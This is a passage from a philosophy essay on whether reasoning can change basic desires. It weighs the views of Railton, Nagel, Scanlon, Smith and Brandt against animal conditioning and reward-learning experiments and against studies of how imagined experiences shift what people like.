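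If Pober is right, reasoning may change basic desires more easily than the original theory suggests. The reward system computes the expectations involved, and they aren't beliefs, so Homer could be sure that the bar would disappoint him and still salivate. But the dopamine measurements from mice tracking a hidden state suggest that inference can influence these expectations. Suppose someone tells Homer that the manufacturer has doubled the sugar, and his mouth stops watering at once. On Pober's theory, reasoning would then have weakened a basic desire. In the terms used here, though, Homer's learned value would have fallen, while the reward he gets from a given level of sweetness would be the same. Someone can therefore accept that reasoning changes basic desires, in Pober's sense, and still deny that it changes the reward rule.

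### Desires that learn from experience

In another chapter of the collection edited by Lauria and Deonna, Peter Railton argues that desires change through learning in much the same way as beliefs. He describes a young lawyer who longs to become a partner in a leading firm and gradually stops wanting it as she finds out what the life is like. A traditional Humean would say that she wanted a satisfying life all along and was wrong about how to get one, so only her beliefs changed.

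Railton thinks a desire can itself learn from experience. On his model, a desire for something combines a favourable feeling towards it, an expectation that it will be satisfying, and a motivation to bring it about. The feeling strengthens or weakens depending on whether experience meets the expectation. Beliefs work the same way, with confidence in place of favourable feeling. Railton finds support in Hume, who says that people desire nearby things out of proportion to their real value even when "fully convinc'd" that something more distant is better. If Hume is right, a desire can be mistaken even when the person's beliefs are correct.

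Most of this is compatible with the claim that deliberation alone can't change basic desires, because the lawyer learned by living the life she had wanted. Hume's remark even supports the claim, since the people he describes have reached the right conclusion but still want the wrong things. Railton also says that we can't desire at will, and that adding the idea of goodness to the idea of a thing doesn't make us want it.

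But he also makes a bolder claim, that people can acquire new motivations, including new intrinsic desires, for whatever they can see in a favourable enough light. His example is advertisements that show watches beside attractive, confident people and make viewers want one without any experience of owning it. A Humean can reply that the viewers already wanted to be attractive and confident. And if the advertisement did create a basic desire, it would have done so through an image, by something closer to conditioning than to argument. To tell whether the reward rule had changed, we would need to know whether viewers still wanted the watch after learning that it impressed nobody.

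### Desires that answer to judgement

Thomas Nagel challenges this argument more directly in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Some desires, such as hunger, simply come over us, but he thinks we arrive at others by recognising a reason. A man who isn't hungry may buy food because he sees that he will be hungry tomorrow. On Nagel's view, the man wants to go to the shop only because the prospect of tomorrow's hunger moves him, so his desire doesn't explain why it moves him.

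Humeans reply that the man already wanted not to go hungry. Nagel could answer that this only restates, in terms of desire, that tomorrow's hunger can move him. Sinhababu's account makes the dispute less about wording. If the man was already averse to going hungry, he should feel uneasy when he hears that the shops will be shut, before he works out what to do about it. If he feels nothing until he has judged that he has a reason to act, Nagel's description fits better.

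T. M. Scanlon goes further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the desires that motivate us are judgements about what we have reason to do. Schroeder attacks this view in his chapter. As Parkinson's disease destroys the cells that carry dopamine to the motor part of the basal ganglia, people find it harder to start actions and to switch between them, and a total loss leaves them paralysed. Yet what they say they have reason to do doesn't change. If their judgements were events in the reward system, the disease would have removed those judgements, a conclusion Schroeder finds extraordinary. He adds that activity in the reward system normally causes pleasure, while judging that one has a reason normally doesn't.

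Scanlon's defenders could treat the reward system as a necessary part of any sincere judgement about reasons. Schroeder thinks this is their most promising option, but points out that perceptions can also drive the system. The taste of a mango can make someone reach for another slice without any judgement about reasons. Scanlon would have to deny that reaching for the slice is a genuine action, or claim that the taste can't move her unless she judges that she has a reason.

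This is good evidence that judgement and reward contribute separately to action, but much weaker evidence that judgement can't change what the reward system responds to. A person could need dopamine to act on any of her desires and still have acquired some of them by reasoning. Sinhababu, replying to critics of his book, says that Scanlon's theory must accurately describe what happens in human minds if it is to apply to human desires. That is fair, but the second and third premises of the argument from the reward system must also meet this requirement.

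Alex Gregory holds that desiring to do something and believing that one has a reason to do it are the same state. If he is right, reasoning that changes the belief also changes the desire, and the Humean principle is false.

Humeans can object that animals seem to have desires without beliefs about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar puzzle for theories that equate desiring something with believing it is good, since rats want to get away from cats but don't seem to have any idea of goodness.

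David Lewis developed a mathematical objection to the claim that a rational person desires something exactly as strongly as she believes it to be good. Let A be the proposition that a new park opens, and let G be the proposition that its opening is good. According to the claim, the strength of her desire for A equals the probability she gives to G. In one standard form of decision theory, the desirability of A is the average value of the ways A could come true, weighted by how likely each is given A. So learning that A is true shouldn't change how desirable A is.

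Suppose she starts by giving a probability of ¼ to each of the four combinations of A and G being true or false. Then she learns that at least one of them is true. Three combinations remain, with a probability of ⅓ each. G is true in two of them, so her desire for A is now ⅔. Next she learns that A is true. Two combinations remain, and G is true in one of them, so her desire for A falls to ½, even though learning A wasn't supposed to change it.

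Lewis's result shows that one simple equation fails, in which the strength of a desire equals the probability of a belief. Philosophers who want to keep the link between desire and belief have proposed other ways to state it within decision theory, and some doubt that decision theory formalises the right things. Gregory's theory concerns reasons for action and doesn't need the equation.

Even if Gregory's theory is right, it implies little about reward. On his theory, a woman who concludes that she has reason to learn Latin thereby wants to learn it. But this is a change in her beliefs, and it doesn't settle whether translating Virgil gives her a reward signal.

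### Reasoning about ends

Some of the hardest deliberation is about what one's ends are, although the Humean principle can make practical reasoning look like a search for means. Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson have argued that much of this deliberation consists in making a vague end more specific. For example, someone may want a satisfying profession without knowing what would count as one. When she concludes that teaching would, she acquires a realizer desire to teach.

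This kind of reasoning starts from a desire, so it obeys Sinhababu's principle. Her description of teaching changes, because she now sees it as satisfying work, and her goal becomes more definite, but the reward rule can stay the same. She may say that she now wants to teach for its own sake, and Richardson would allow that the specific end can be a final one. We could test whether she does by asking what would happen if she came to think that teaching wasn't satisfying after all. If her interest disappeared, teaching was only an instance of what she had wanted before. If it survived, she would have acquired a desire that specification alone doesn't explain.

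David Schmidtz describes people who adopt ends because they want to have ends. A young man with nothing to live for may decide that he needs a vocation and settle on medicine. His desire for a vocation explains the choice, but he can't satisfy it by treating patients as a means to having something to do. He has to care about curing them for its own sake. His reasoning has a desire among its premises and seems to have a new basic desire as its conclusion, so the case is consistent with Sinhababu's principle but conflicts with the stronger claim that reasoning can't create basic desires at all.

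How much deliberation achieves depends on when he starts to care about curing people. Deliberation can give him a new goal in an afternoon. But if he starts to care only after several years on the wards, experience produced that desire, just as it did in the man who drank unsweetened tea until he liked it.

Michael Smith gives reasoning a larger role. According to Sinhababu, Smith thinks that we create and destroy basic desires mainly by asking whether our desires form a coherent and unified whole. For example, a woman might care about her nieces and her friends' children but not about children elsewhere. She notices that a general concern for children would make better sense of her particular concerns, and comes to believe that she would have it if she were fully rational. On Smith's view, this belief can give her the general concern.

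Smith regards himself as a Humean because he holds that every action requires a desire. But his account violates Sinhababu's principle, because the woman's premises are beliefs about her desires, not desires themselves. If the reasoning gave her a lasting concern for children she had never thought about, and she was now pleased when they did well, she would have changed her reward rule.

A Humean would say that she must have wanted to be coherent. Smith can reply that a tendency towards coherence is part of being rational and needn't be a further desire, just as someone can draw a valid inference without an extra premise that she should draw it. The reply is reasonable, but it shows only how a rational person would change, not whether people do change this way. The withdrawal test would provide evidence about that. If the woman later decided that a fully rational person could care about some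 children and not others, and her general concern vanished, that concern would have depended on her belief throughout.

Dietrich and List's model supports a more cautious claim, because deliberation that makes a new property salient changes φ but not R. It is also compatible with the Humean principle, since the new preference needn't be the conclusion of an inference, and the agent's fixed ordering of properties can serve as an existing desire.

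Hume tells a story that fits the model well. Themistocles had a secret plan to make Athens supreme at sea by burning the other Greek fleets in a nearby port. Because he couldn't announce it, the Athenians had him explain it to Aristides, who reported that the plan was extremely advantageous and extremely unjust. They rejected it unanimously. Hume disputed a historian's claim that this proved how much they loved justice, because they had heard only the word "advantage", which is too general to excite anyone. On Sinhababu's reading, if they had pictured the burning ships and the undefended coasts, the same desires would have motivated them more strongly, and they might well have voted the other way.

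## What conditioning experiments with animals show

Hume's Athenians knew that the plan was advantageous but were barely moved by it. Psychologists have found a comparable gap between knowledge and motivation in rats. Suppose a rat has learned that pressing a lever produces sugar, and then an illness puts it off the taste. The rat could combine these two lessons and stop pressing, or it could keep pressing until it tasted the sugar again. If it keeps pressing, then knowing an action's outcome isn't enough to change the rat's choice, and it has to experience that outcome again.

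### Rats that work for food they no longer like

Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson ran this experiment in 1991, and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill describes it in a lecture, *Two Kinds of Motivational State*. Rats learned to press a lever for a sucrose solution, which was new to them. The experimenters then made some rats ill immediately after they drank sucrose, which gives rats an aversion to the taste, and others after a delay too long to produce one. Next, some rats from each group drank sucrose again while the rest drank water. Finally, all the rats returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, so they couldn't learn more about sucrose during the test.

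Lever pressing fell only in the rats that had acquired an aversion to sucrose and then tasted it again. Rats that had the aversion but had drunk only water kept pressing for sucrose, even though it would have disgusted them. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that the animals "must also have an opportunity to contact the reinforcer after aversion conditioning" for their pressing to change.

Balleine reported a similar result with hunger in 1992. In Rigoli's account, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food, and Balleine then let some of them eat their fill. With the lever disconnected, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When the lever delivered food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials.

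But the rats also had to push open a flap to reach the food, and their current hunger affected this step immediately. Rats that had trained hungry and were now full pressed the lever often but didn't open the flap. Rats that had trained full and were now hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often.

Dickinson and Balleine explain this by distinguishing two influences on behaviour. A rat presses the lever because it expects food and assigns the food a certain worth. Hunger changes that worth only through incentive learning, in which the rat eats the food while full and learns that it is worth little in that state. Opening the flap is more like a reaction to the food nearby, and hunger affects such reactions without any learning.

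Dickinson once had a similar experience, which Butterfill retells in *Preference vs Aversion*. He ate watermelon for the first time, drank red wine soon afterwards and fell ill. The next day he was thirsty and walked back to the melon stall. His appetite faded only when he saw the slices, and when he took a bite he found he had an aversion to the taste.

Butterfill infers that rats and people have at least two kinds of motivational state. States such as hunger, thirst and disgust directly affect reactions to things that are present, while preferences guide actions chosen for their outcomes. The two usually agree, but not through inference, since a full rat doesn't conclude that food is no longer worth pressing a lever for. Butterfill calls the task of explaining this agreement the interface problem. Incentive learning is part of the solution, because eating while full corrects the preference,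 but it can't explain how an animal could respond appropriately in a state it has never been in before.

The illness changed part of the sick rats' reward rule. Sucrose would now have produced a different reward when they tasted it, and thinking didn't cause that change. But the rats still assigned sucrose the same worth when choosing whether to press. So the reward an animal gets from an outcome can differ from the worth it uses in planning, at least until it meets the outcome again. The reverse could be true of the woman in the bakery. Even if the label led her to assign doughnuts a lower worth when deciding what to buy, she might get just as much reward from eating one.

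How much experience an animal needs depends partly on how it generalises. In another experiment by Dickinson and Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar solution and pull a chain for food pellets. When they were thirsty instead, they didn't favour the lever, although the solution would have quenched their thirst. Rats that had previously drunk the solution while thirsty did favour the lever. With a weaker solution, rats favoured the lever even without that experience. Dickinson and Balleine suggest that the weak solution tasted like water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty.

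### A repulsive cue that became attractive

Robinson and Berridge's *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013) reports a result that seems to conflict with these. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then water about three times as salty as the sea (9 per cent sodium chloride) flowed into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. Another lever, with a different sound, came before sucrose, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats didn't have to press any of them. They learned to approach and nibble the sucrose lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

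After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the 12 rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together mimic a severe lack of sodium. The next day they presented the salt lever without any salt. The rats approached the lever the first time it appeared and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it, although the strong salt solution had always tasted disgusting to them. Their interest in the sucrose lever didn't increase, and they still almost completely ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so a general rise in excitement can't explain the change.

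Later that day the rats got the salty water and showed signs of pleasure, such as sticking out their tongues, 40 times as often as on any previous day. Once their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever repelled them again, though less than before, even though they hadn't tasted the 9 per cent solution again.

The rats' valuation of the lever therefore changed without new contact with the outcome. That doesn't mean that their reward rule changed. An animal that lacks sodium may die, so evolution had good reason to build in a rule that saltiness is rewarding when sodium is low and strong saltiness is unpleasant otherwise. The earlier formula can represent this by adding the state of the body, b, as an input:

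r = R(φ(o), g, b)

The injections changed b, the state of the rat's body. Treating that state as an input isn't an arbitrary way of keeping R fixed, because experimenters can measure and alter sodium levels independently of how a rat behaves towards a lever. The partial return of the old reaction also fits a change in b with R fixed, much as a return to the old valuation does in a withdrawal test.

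The state may not have been new to the rats. They may have been slightly short of salt at times, and their ordinary feed may have tasted slightly salty, in which case they could have generalised from experience. Robinson and Berridge also allow that training with the sucrose lever may have made it easier for the rats to find any lever attractive. But earlier experiments had similar results. Rats short of sodium drank more of an almond or banana solution that experimenters had paired with salt, and returned to places where they had found salt.

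### Why cues and chosen actions respond differently

Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with studies in which rats newly deprived of salt did not pursue actions that had produced it until they had tasted salt in the new state. They explain the difference by what the animal retrieves from memory. If the rat recalls how good the salt was, it recalls something disgusting and has no reason to act. If the lever instead brings back the sensation of saltiness, the brain can re-evaluate that sensation based on the rat's current need.

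Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, put the point in terms of reinforcement learning. Researchers had usually assumed that animals respond to cues using stored values alone. If so, the salt lever should have stayed repulsive until the rats tasted salt in their new state. Dayan and Berridge argue that responses to cues can also be model-based, meaning that the animal represents the particular outcome that is coming and values it partly according to the current state of its body and brain.

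Robinson and Berridge use an equation from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, by Zhang and colleagues (2009), to describe the shift:

Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Ṽ(s) is the cue's current attractiveness, r is the value the animal has learned to associate with it, and κ represents the animal's current state. In the state the animal was trained in, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. Suppose that value is −2 and nothing of value comes later. If salt deprivation raises κ to about 55, its natural logarithm is about 4, and the cue's attractiveness rises from −2 to 2 without any new learning.

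The equation alone doesn't explain why the sucrose lever's attractiveness stayed the same, because a single κ applied to every cue would have made that lever more attractive too. So κ has to depend on what the cue predicts, which is why the memory of a specific taste matters.

*Reward Bases* (2024) describes a model that avoids this problem by learning a separate value for each type of reward and weighting each value by the animal's current state. If a lever predicts one unit of saltiness and the weight on saltiness changes from −2 to 2, the lever's value also changes from −2 to 2, while a lever that predicts sucrose keeps its value. The model can also explain why a lever linked to a devalued reward produces a smaller dopamine response on the first trial after devaluation. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found a rapid change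 of this kind in rats. Once the rats had eaten their fill, a cue for food triggered less dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, although the researchers hadn't paired the cue with the food again.

A cue can make an animal more active without directing it towards the right action. In 1983 Dickinson and Nicholas trained some rats to press a lever for access to salty water, while plain water became available regardless of what they did. For other rats, the lever gave access to plain water and the salty water came free. Dickinson and Nicholas then deprived the rats of salt and disconnected the lever. A rat that chose to press because it expected salt should have pressed more if the lever had previously given salty water. But the two groups pressed equally often, even though their need for salt affected how much they pressed. Perhaps simply being in a chamber where they had tasted salt stirred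 them to act, and the lever was an obvious thing to act on. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, say of rats energised by cues for sucrose that in a sense they don't know what they are working for. (This is Terry Robinson; Mike Robinson ran the salt experiment.)

Timing may also matter. In the salt experiment, the water arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, whereas a rat pressing for food had to walk over and open the flap before it could eat. Balleine's group later found that incentive learning had little effect on actions immediately before the outcome but a larger effect on earlier ones.

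That would make sense if the brain made two sorts of prediction. Specific predictions, such as that salt is about to reach the tongue, might cover only the next few seconds but feed into inborn circuits that take account of the body's needs. A more general prediction of how good things will be might extend much further ahead but rely on past rewards. The brain of a salt-deprived rat could then contain all the information needed to work out that a distant lever was worth pressing, but in parts that didn't combine it. Similarly, Dickinson could have set out for the stall because of the general prediction, then lost his appetite when the melon was close enough for the specific prediction to take effect.

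The explanation based on timing is hard to separate from the one based on cues, because a rat close to the food is also surrounded by cues for it. Opening the flap is as much an action as pressing the lever, and hunger directly controls it, which supports the timing explanation. But the flap may also have smelled of food, so cues could explain the result too.

### How a light becomes worth working for

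Evolution could have built in the salt-deprived rats' taste for salt. It did not build in a desire for a particular light or tone, so if an animal comes to want one for its own sake, it has learned a new end. Rats will work for a conditioned reinforcer, such as a light that has been paired with food, but they might do so only because they still expect the food.

To rule this out, Rigoli relies on a devaluation experiment by Parkinson and colleagues. The experimenters showed animals a visual cue followed by sugar water, then gave them sugar water with lithium chloride, which makes them sick. Afterwards the animals pressed a lever that produced only the cue, even though the sugar water it had predicted was no longer worth having. Habit can't explain this either, because they had never pressed the lever for sugar water.

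On Rigoli's account, a new end forms in two steps. While the cue is followed by food, the animal learns a value for the cue and stores it separately from its knowledge of what the cue predicts. Later, when the animal chooses what to do, this stored value enters the reward function, and the animal treats the cue as an end. Rigoli suggests that evolution favoured this because planning all the way to food is often too complicated, and aiming for something that usually leads to food is easier.

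A sceptic can accept the experiment but deny that the reward rule changed. Suppose the cue has a stored value of 0.75 and brings no reward of its own. Its appearance then raises the animal's expectations, which can reinforce pressing. Making the animal sick of sugar water doesn't lower the stored value until the cue appears again. An agent with a fixed reward rule would therefore produce the same result as Parkinson and colleagues found if it relied on stored values.

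Rigoli considers the objection that stored values can't, by definition, be part of a reward function, and replies that this would rule out learned reward functions from the start. The reply is fair, but the sceptic doesn't need that definition, because the two accounts predict different things if the cue keeps appearing and nothing follows it. A stored value would keep falling, as the tone's did when no cheese came. If the cue itself produced a reward of 0.75, its value would stay at 0.75 however often it appeared alone.

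According to Rigoli, conditioned reinforcers gradually stop motivating animals when they repeatedly appear without the original reward, which favours the sceptic. Rigoli suggests that the value may survive, as other conditioned responses do, in places where the animal hasn't yet learned that the reward no longer follows. But nobody has established whether conditioned reinforcers recover in this way, and a value that recovered only in new places might still be a stored value.

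Rigoli uses "reward function" to mean the numbers an agent assigns to outcomes when planning, which explains part of the disagreement. In that sense his conclusion is reasonable, because the animals acted as if the cue were worth having regardless of what it led to. Further evidence would be needed to show that the cue also changed the rule that generates rewards when outcomes arrive. The sick rats showed that the values used in planning can differ from the rewards this rule generates.

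In Rescorla's work on second-order conditioning, animals first learned that a visual cue predicted food, then heard a tone followed by the visual cue, without any food. When Rescorla later devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue but continued to respond to the tone. Rigoli infers that the tone had become an end in itself, with a value that no longer depended on food. He considers the visual cue partly an end and partly a means, because animals in the experiment by Parkinson and colleagues still worked for such a cue after devaluation, while Rescorla's animals stopped responding to it.

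However, an animal can react to a tone without wanting to hear it. The tone may simply have become linked to the reaction that the visual cue used to produce. To find out, an experimenter would have to test whether animals will work to produce the tone after the food has lost its value, and Rigoli notes that nobody has done this yet.

Learned ends may also include things to avoid. Rats avoid pressing a lever if doing so produces a cue that used to come before a shock, and they favour options that produce a signal that no shock is coming. Pigeons prefer a food cue alone to the same cue presented with a signal that used to mean no food. These results fit Rigoli's account, but they don't establish that the animals care about the signals for their own sake. Rigoli says no one has ruled out that animals seek the safety signal only because it predicts the absence of shock.

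A study of rats complicates Schroeder's suggestion that the orbitofrontal cortex applies the reward rule. Burke and colleagues damaged this region and concluded that it matters when a rat seeks a cue as a means to a particular reward, but not when the cue has value of its own. If they are right, at least some learned value depends on other parts of the brain. The amygdala is a candidate, though Rigoli says the necessary experiments haven't been done.

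### Taking ends from other people

Conditioned reinforcement depends on pairing a stimulus with a reward, even if the learner only watches the pairing happen to others. Rigoli thinks people can also acquire ends more directly, by inferring what someone else wants and coming to want it too. He calls this imitative incentive learning.

The best evidence Rigoli finds comes from Greer and Singer-Dudek, who worked with children aged three to five. At first, getting a small plastic disc for correct answers didn't improve the children's performance. The children then watched others receive discs, but couldn't see what those others had done to get them. Afterward, getting discs improved the children's performance on another task. No one had paired the discs with sweets or praise, so Rigoli concludes that the children had come to want the discs for their own sake.

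The children might also have wanted discs to have what the others had, or assumed that anything handed out so carefully must be good for something. A devaluation test would help. It would check whether the children still worked for discs after learning that their peers had been collecting them to swap for stickers, and that the stickers had run out.

Other studies of imitation are harder to interpret. Garvert and colleagues asked people to choose between smaller rewards soon and larger rewards later, first for themselves and then for someone else whose preferences they learned from feedback. When they chose for themselves again, their preferences had moved towards the other person's. Rigoli notes that the feedback may have acted as approval, so the shift could be conditioned reinforcement. Najar and colleagues removed the feedback and still found that watching another person choose between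 two cues influenced people. But choosing a cue could win money, and the observers may only have inferred which one was more likely to pay.

If imitative incentive learning exists, it is closer to deliberation than anything that happened to the rats, because it begins with an inference about what another person wants. But going from "she wants the disc" to wanting it oneself isn't an inference in the same sense. On Rigoli's account, this step depends on a disposition to adopt other people's goals, which would probably have evolved because it helps people cooperate.

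Rigoli is also unsure whether abstract things, such as being generous or respecting tradition, can become ends through conditioning. He imagines someone whose family and friends approve when he attends religious services, wears traditional clothes and obeys his parents, until he values each of these for itself. His brain might then infer that all three are ways of respecting tradition, and he might begin to pursue tradition in situations where nobody had rewarded him for it. This resembles Smith's example of the woman who moves from caring about particular children to caring about children in general. If Rigoli's case occurred, reasoning would have derived a more general end from the specific ones that conditioning produced. Rigoli presents this as speculation, and no one has tested it.

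### From rats to deliberation

Rats can combine information to some extent. Gonzalez and Diamond let rats walk down an alley to an empty box and later placed them directly in the box when it contained food. The next time the rats were in the alley, they ran to the box, although running there had never brought them food. Balleine and Dickinson's rats did something similar. Once they had tasted the sucrose again and found it disgusting, they pressed the lever less, without first having to press it and get something disgusting. So their difficulty had been that they didn't yet know the sucrose's worth had changed, not that they couldn't work out what followed from its worth.

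These experiments are limited in what they can show about people, because a rat can discover a new aversion to sucrose only by tasting the sucrose or at least coming close to it. The rat may press the lever because it lacks this information, and no one can tell it in words. A person who hears that a food will now disgust her can stop buying it without taking a bite. Her planning would then have changed through thought alone, which the rats' planning apparently didn't, but the disgust itself would still have come from the illness. Imagining the taste vividly might also have some of the same effect as tasting it, and Rigoli doubts that verbal instruction is a separate way of acquiring ends. Lever-pressing experiments with rats can't settle either question.

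Human taste aversions indicate more directly what beliefs can and can't change. In a passage that Butterfill quotes, the psychologist Michael Domjan writes that food aversions can form independently of rational thought and even contradict a person's own view of what made her ill. Someone who is certain that wine made her ill may still develop an aversion to the melon she ate with it. She could reason that melon is harmless and order it, yet find it repulsive when it arrives. Her belief would then have guided her choice without restoring the reward she used to get from the taste. Aversions to food that seems to have caused illness are probably among the hardest for beliefs to influence, because a mistake about poison can be fatal. It would therefore be rash to assume that a liking for applause or plastic discs is equally resistant.

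## Changing a desire by repeated vivid thought

Someone who knows that melon didn't make her ill, but still finds it repulsive, might try repeatedly recalling that fact. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that people can weaken or remove even basic desires by thinking of the relevant facts repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments. He called this cognitive psychotherapy, though it differs from the treatments that usually go by that name.

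As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt excluded from the process anything that might bring in outside values, such as another person's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, or artificially induced relaxation. In Brandt's words, the process "relies simply upon reflection on available information", which makes it very close to deliberation alone. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, adds that this information includes accepted science, publicly accessible evidence and the principles of logic, and that the thinker must go through every item that would affect the desire.

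Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this procedure or if the procedure would produce it, and irrational if it couldn't survive. He then defines "good" as what it is rational to desire. He is concerned with basic desires, so the woman in the bakery would have to want the doughnut itself less, not just fear what the sugar will do to her.

### How thinking might weaken a desire

Brandt took his mechanisms from the conditioning theory of his day, which held that people learn most of their likes and dislikes by association. Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* describes three ways Brandt thought people could unlearn these likes and dislikes.

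Counterconditioning pairs a stimulus with something unpleasant in place of the pleasant thing that originally made it attractive. This mechanism would fit Piper's example of a desire that facts might extinguish, a young person's wish to start smoking. Whenever she feels tempted, she pictures herself dying of lung cancer. She has to picture this while she is thinking of the cigarette.

Inhibition, like extinction, works through the absence of an expected outcome. Piper imagines children who associate play with their parents' disapproval and grow into joyless adults with an aversion to relaxation and humour. If such an adult repeatedly thinks about playing and nothing bad follows, the aversion should fade.

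Brandt's argument relies most on discrimination, in which people remind themselves how one thing differs from others they have lumped together with it. For example, someone who was once bitten by a dog may dislike all dogs. If she keeps noticing how her neighbour's spaniel differs from that dog, her dislike should shrink until it covers only dogs like the one that bit her.

Generalising from an untypical example, as she did, is one of four mistakes that Brandt thought could make a desire irrational. The others are relying on false beliefs, adopting attitudes from advertising or culture without experience of the thing, and carrying the effects of severe early deprivation into adult life. Piper illustrates false beliefs with someone who wants to be a stockbroker because he thinks his parents want him to be financially secure, and then discovers that they care more about his happiness. But he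 wanted the job as a means of pleasing them, so losing interest in it would not be evidence about basic desires.

Desires caused by deprivation are a better test. A man who grew up poor may want wealth for its own sake, and on Brandt's view he might want it less once he reflects on where the desire came from. Piper doubts this, because thinking about his childhood might make him proud of how far he has come and so strengthen the desire. The desire may also be so much a part of his character that no amount of reflection could remove it.

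### Which desires would survive

Velleman argues that the outcome of the procedure depends on how the thinker represents the facts. Suppose the woman in the bakery confronts her desire for a doughnut with the amount of sugar in it. She could picture the sugar as a stack of cubes, as a bar on a chart, or as glaze melting on her tongue. All three pictures are accurate and could be vivid, but the cubes might put her off while the glaze made her hungrier. Brandt can't tell her to pick the one that best conveys what the doughnut is worth, because he wants the procedure to settle what is worth wanting without relying on value judgements.

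He could ask her to use all of them, but then the result might depend on their order and how long she spent on each. Her desire might also return whenever she stopped thinking of sugar cubes. In that case she would have changed only her description of the doughnut, φ, and not her reward rule.

Another difficulty is that some desires might survive any amount of reflection. Brandt accepted that people learn some likings so firmly in early life that nothing extinguishes them, and he wrote, "By my definition these qualify as rational." Sennett gives the example of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, his job and his friends. If he has faced all this and still wants to drink, his desire is rational by Brandt's definition. Sennett says that replying that the man hasn't fully appreciated the facts, without independent evidence of this, assumes what needs to be proved.

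Norman Daniels made a similar complaint in *Can Cognitive Psychotherapy Reconcile Reason and Desire?* (1983), which Sennett discusses. Daniels suggested using more powerful techniques on clearly mistaken desires. But then we would have to know beforehand which desires were mistaken, which is what Brandt's procedure was meant to find out.

Daniels's deeper objection is that two of Brandt's aims conflict. Brandt wants to justify a moral code by facts and logic alone, but he also wants the code to appeal to desires that people have or would rationally have. The alcoholic illustrates the difficulty, because even after facts and logic have had their full effect on him, his desires still depend on what he happened to learn earlier in life.

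Brandt also worried that too few desires would survive. If people repeatedly reminded themselves how a thing they like differs from whatever first made them like it, almost any learned liking might weaken a little. His examples included a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother. He answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would actually weaken it, not merely because we can imagine it weakening.

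Piper objects that this is no distinction, since what "would actually" happen under certain conditions is also something we only conceive of. The objection is weak, because a sugar cube would dissolve in water and a marble wouldn't, even if nobody ever puts either in water and we can conceive of both dissolving. Piper is right, though, that Brandt can't tell which desires would actually change just by thinking about it, so he would need evidence.

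### Conditioning and reasoning

Piper's main objection is that Brandt confuses reasoning with conditioning, which works by association. She thinks his theory may distinguish psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, but not rational desires from irrational ones.

Brandt requires a person to think about the relevant facts repeatedly, vividly and at the right time. But repeating an argument or picturing its premises vividly doesn't make the premises support the conclusion any better. Sennett points out that we can take proper account of a fact when forming a belief without meeting any of Brandt's three conditions. If changing a desire requires all three, the facts seem to be acting as stimuli rather than premises. Sennett also notes that many of the therapies Brandt drew on combine facts with relaxation or hypnosis, so their success isn't good evidence of what facts can do alone.

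Brandt could say that repetition only keeps the facts in view, because people easily forget or avoid unwelcome thoughts. This is sometimes true, and repetition alone doesn't show that a change was conditioning. How the change unfolds is better evidence. Piper argues that if exposure to the facts is enough to create a desire, without habituation, then prior deliberation caused it. Someone who stopped wanting veal the moment she learned where it came from would be a plausible case, although an aversion she already had might explain it. If her appetite instead faded over fifty sessions, and faster when the pictures were more vivid, conditioning would be the better explanation.

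It is still unclear why surviving the procedure should make a desire rational. Drugs, psychoanalysis and behavioural training can also change desires, and Sennett asks why the influence of facts should be any more revealing than theirs. For beliefs, the difference is that evidence works through the way people normally form them, while drugs disrupt it. Nobody has shown that facts and the other methods differ in this way when they change desires. Sennett suggests that desires which facts can neither weaken nor strengthen may be neither rational nor irrational, and that description seems to fit the alcoholic's craving better than Brandt's does.

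These criticisms count against Brandt's definition of rational desire, but his claim that vivid thought changes what people want could still be true. Psychologists have tested parts of that claim.

### Places that became more likeable

In *Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations*, Benoit, Paulus and Schacter (2019) asked people to name places and acquaintances from their own lives and rate how much they liked each on a nine-point scale. For each participant, they chose 28 places rated as neutral and paired half with people the participant liked very much and half with people the participant disliked.

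Participants then lay in a brain scanner and imagined meeting each person at the paired place, doing something specific to that place. They imagined each meeting three times, then rated everything again. They liked the places more than before if they had imagined a liked person there, and the increase was larger than for places where they had imagined a disliked person. This difference was d = 0.87, where d is the average difference divided by how much it varied between participants. Only 18 of the original 30 participants contributed data, because two had fallen asleep and ten had moved their heads too much. But a preregistered replication with 30 new participants found a similar effect (d = 0.69).

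The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that tracks how much people value things, was more active when participants imagined a person they liked. This activity also predicted how much more they would come to like the place. Benoit and colleagues interpret this as a transfer of value from the person to the place.

The places where participants had imagined people they disliked also became more likeable, but by a smaller amount. Thinking about anything repeatedly may make it a little more appealing. The study had no places paired with neutral people, so we can't tell whether imagining a disliked person weakened this effect or made no difference.

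A change in what people expect of a place might also explain part of the result. Benoit and colleagues mention earlier findings that imagining an event makes it seem more plausible. Someone who has pictured her best friend at the bus station three times may feel, without quite believing it, that she might run into her friend there.

### Learning from imagined surprises

Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, studied how this learning happens step by step. In each of 96 trials, their 49 participants chose between two acquaintances they felt neutral about, trying to pick the one they would imagine in a pleasant scene. They then spent eight seconds imagining that person in a scene the experimenters supplied, such as the person wishing them well on their birthday or returning their bike broken. For some acquaintances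 80 per cent of the scenes were pleasant, and for others 30 per cent. After each scene participants rated how pleasant it had been to imagine.

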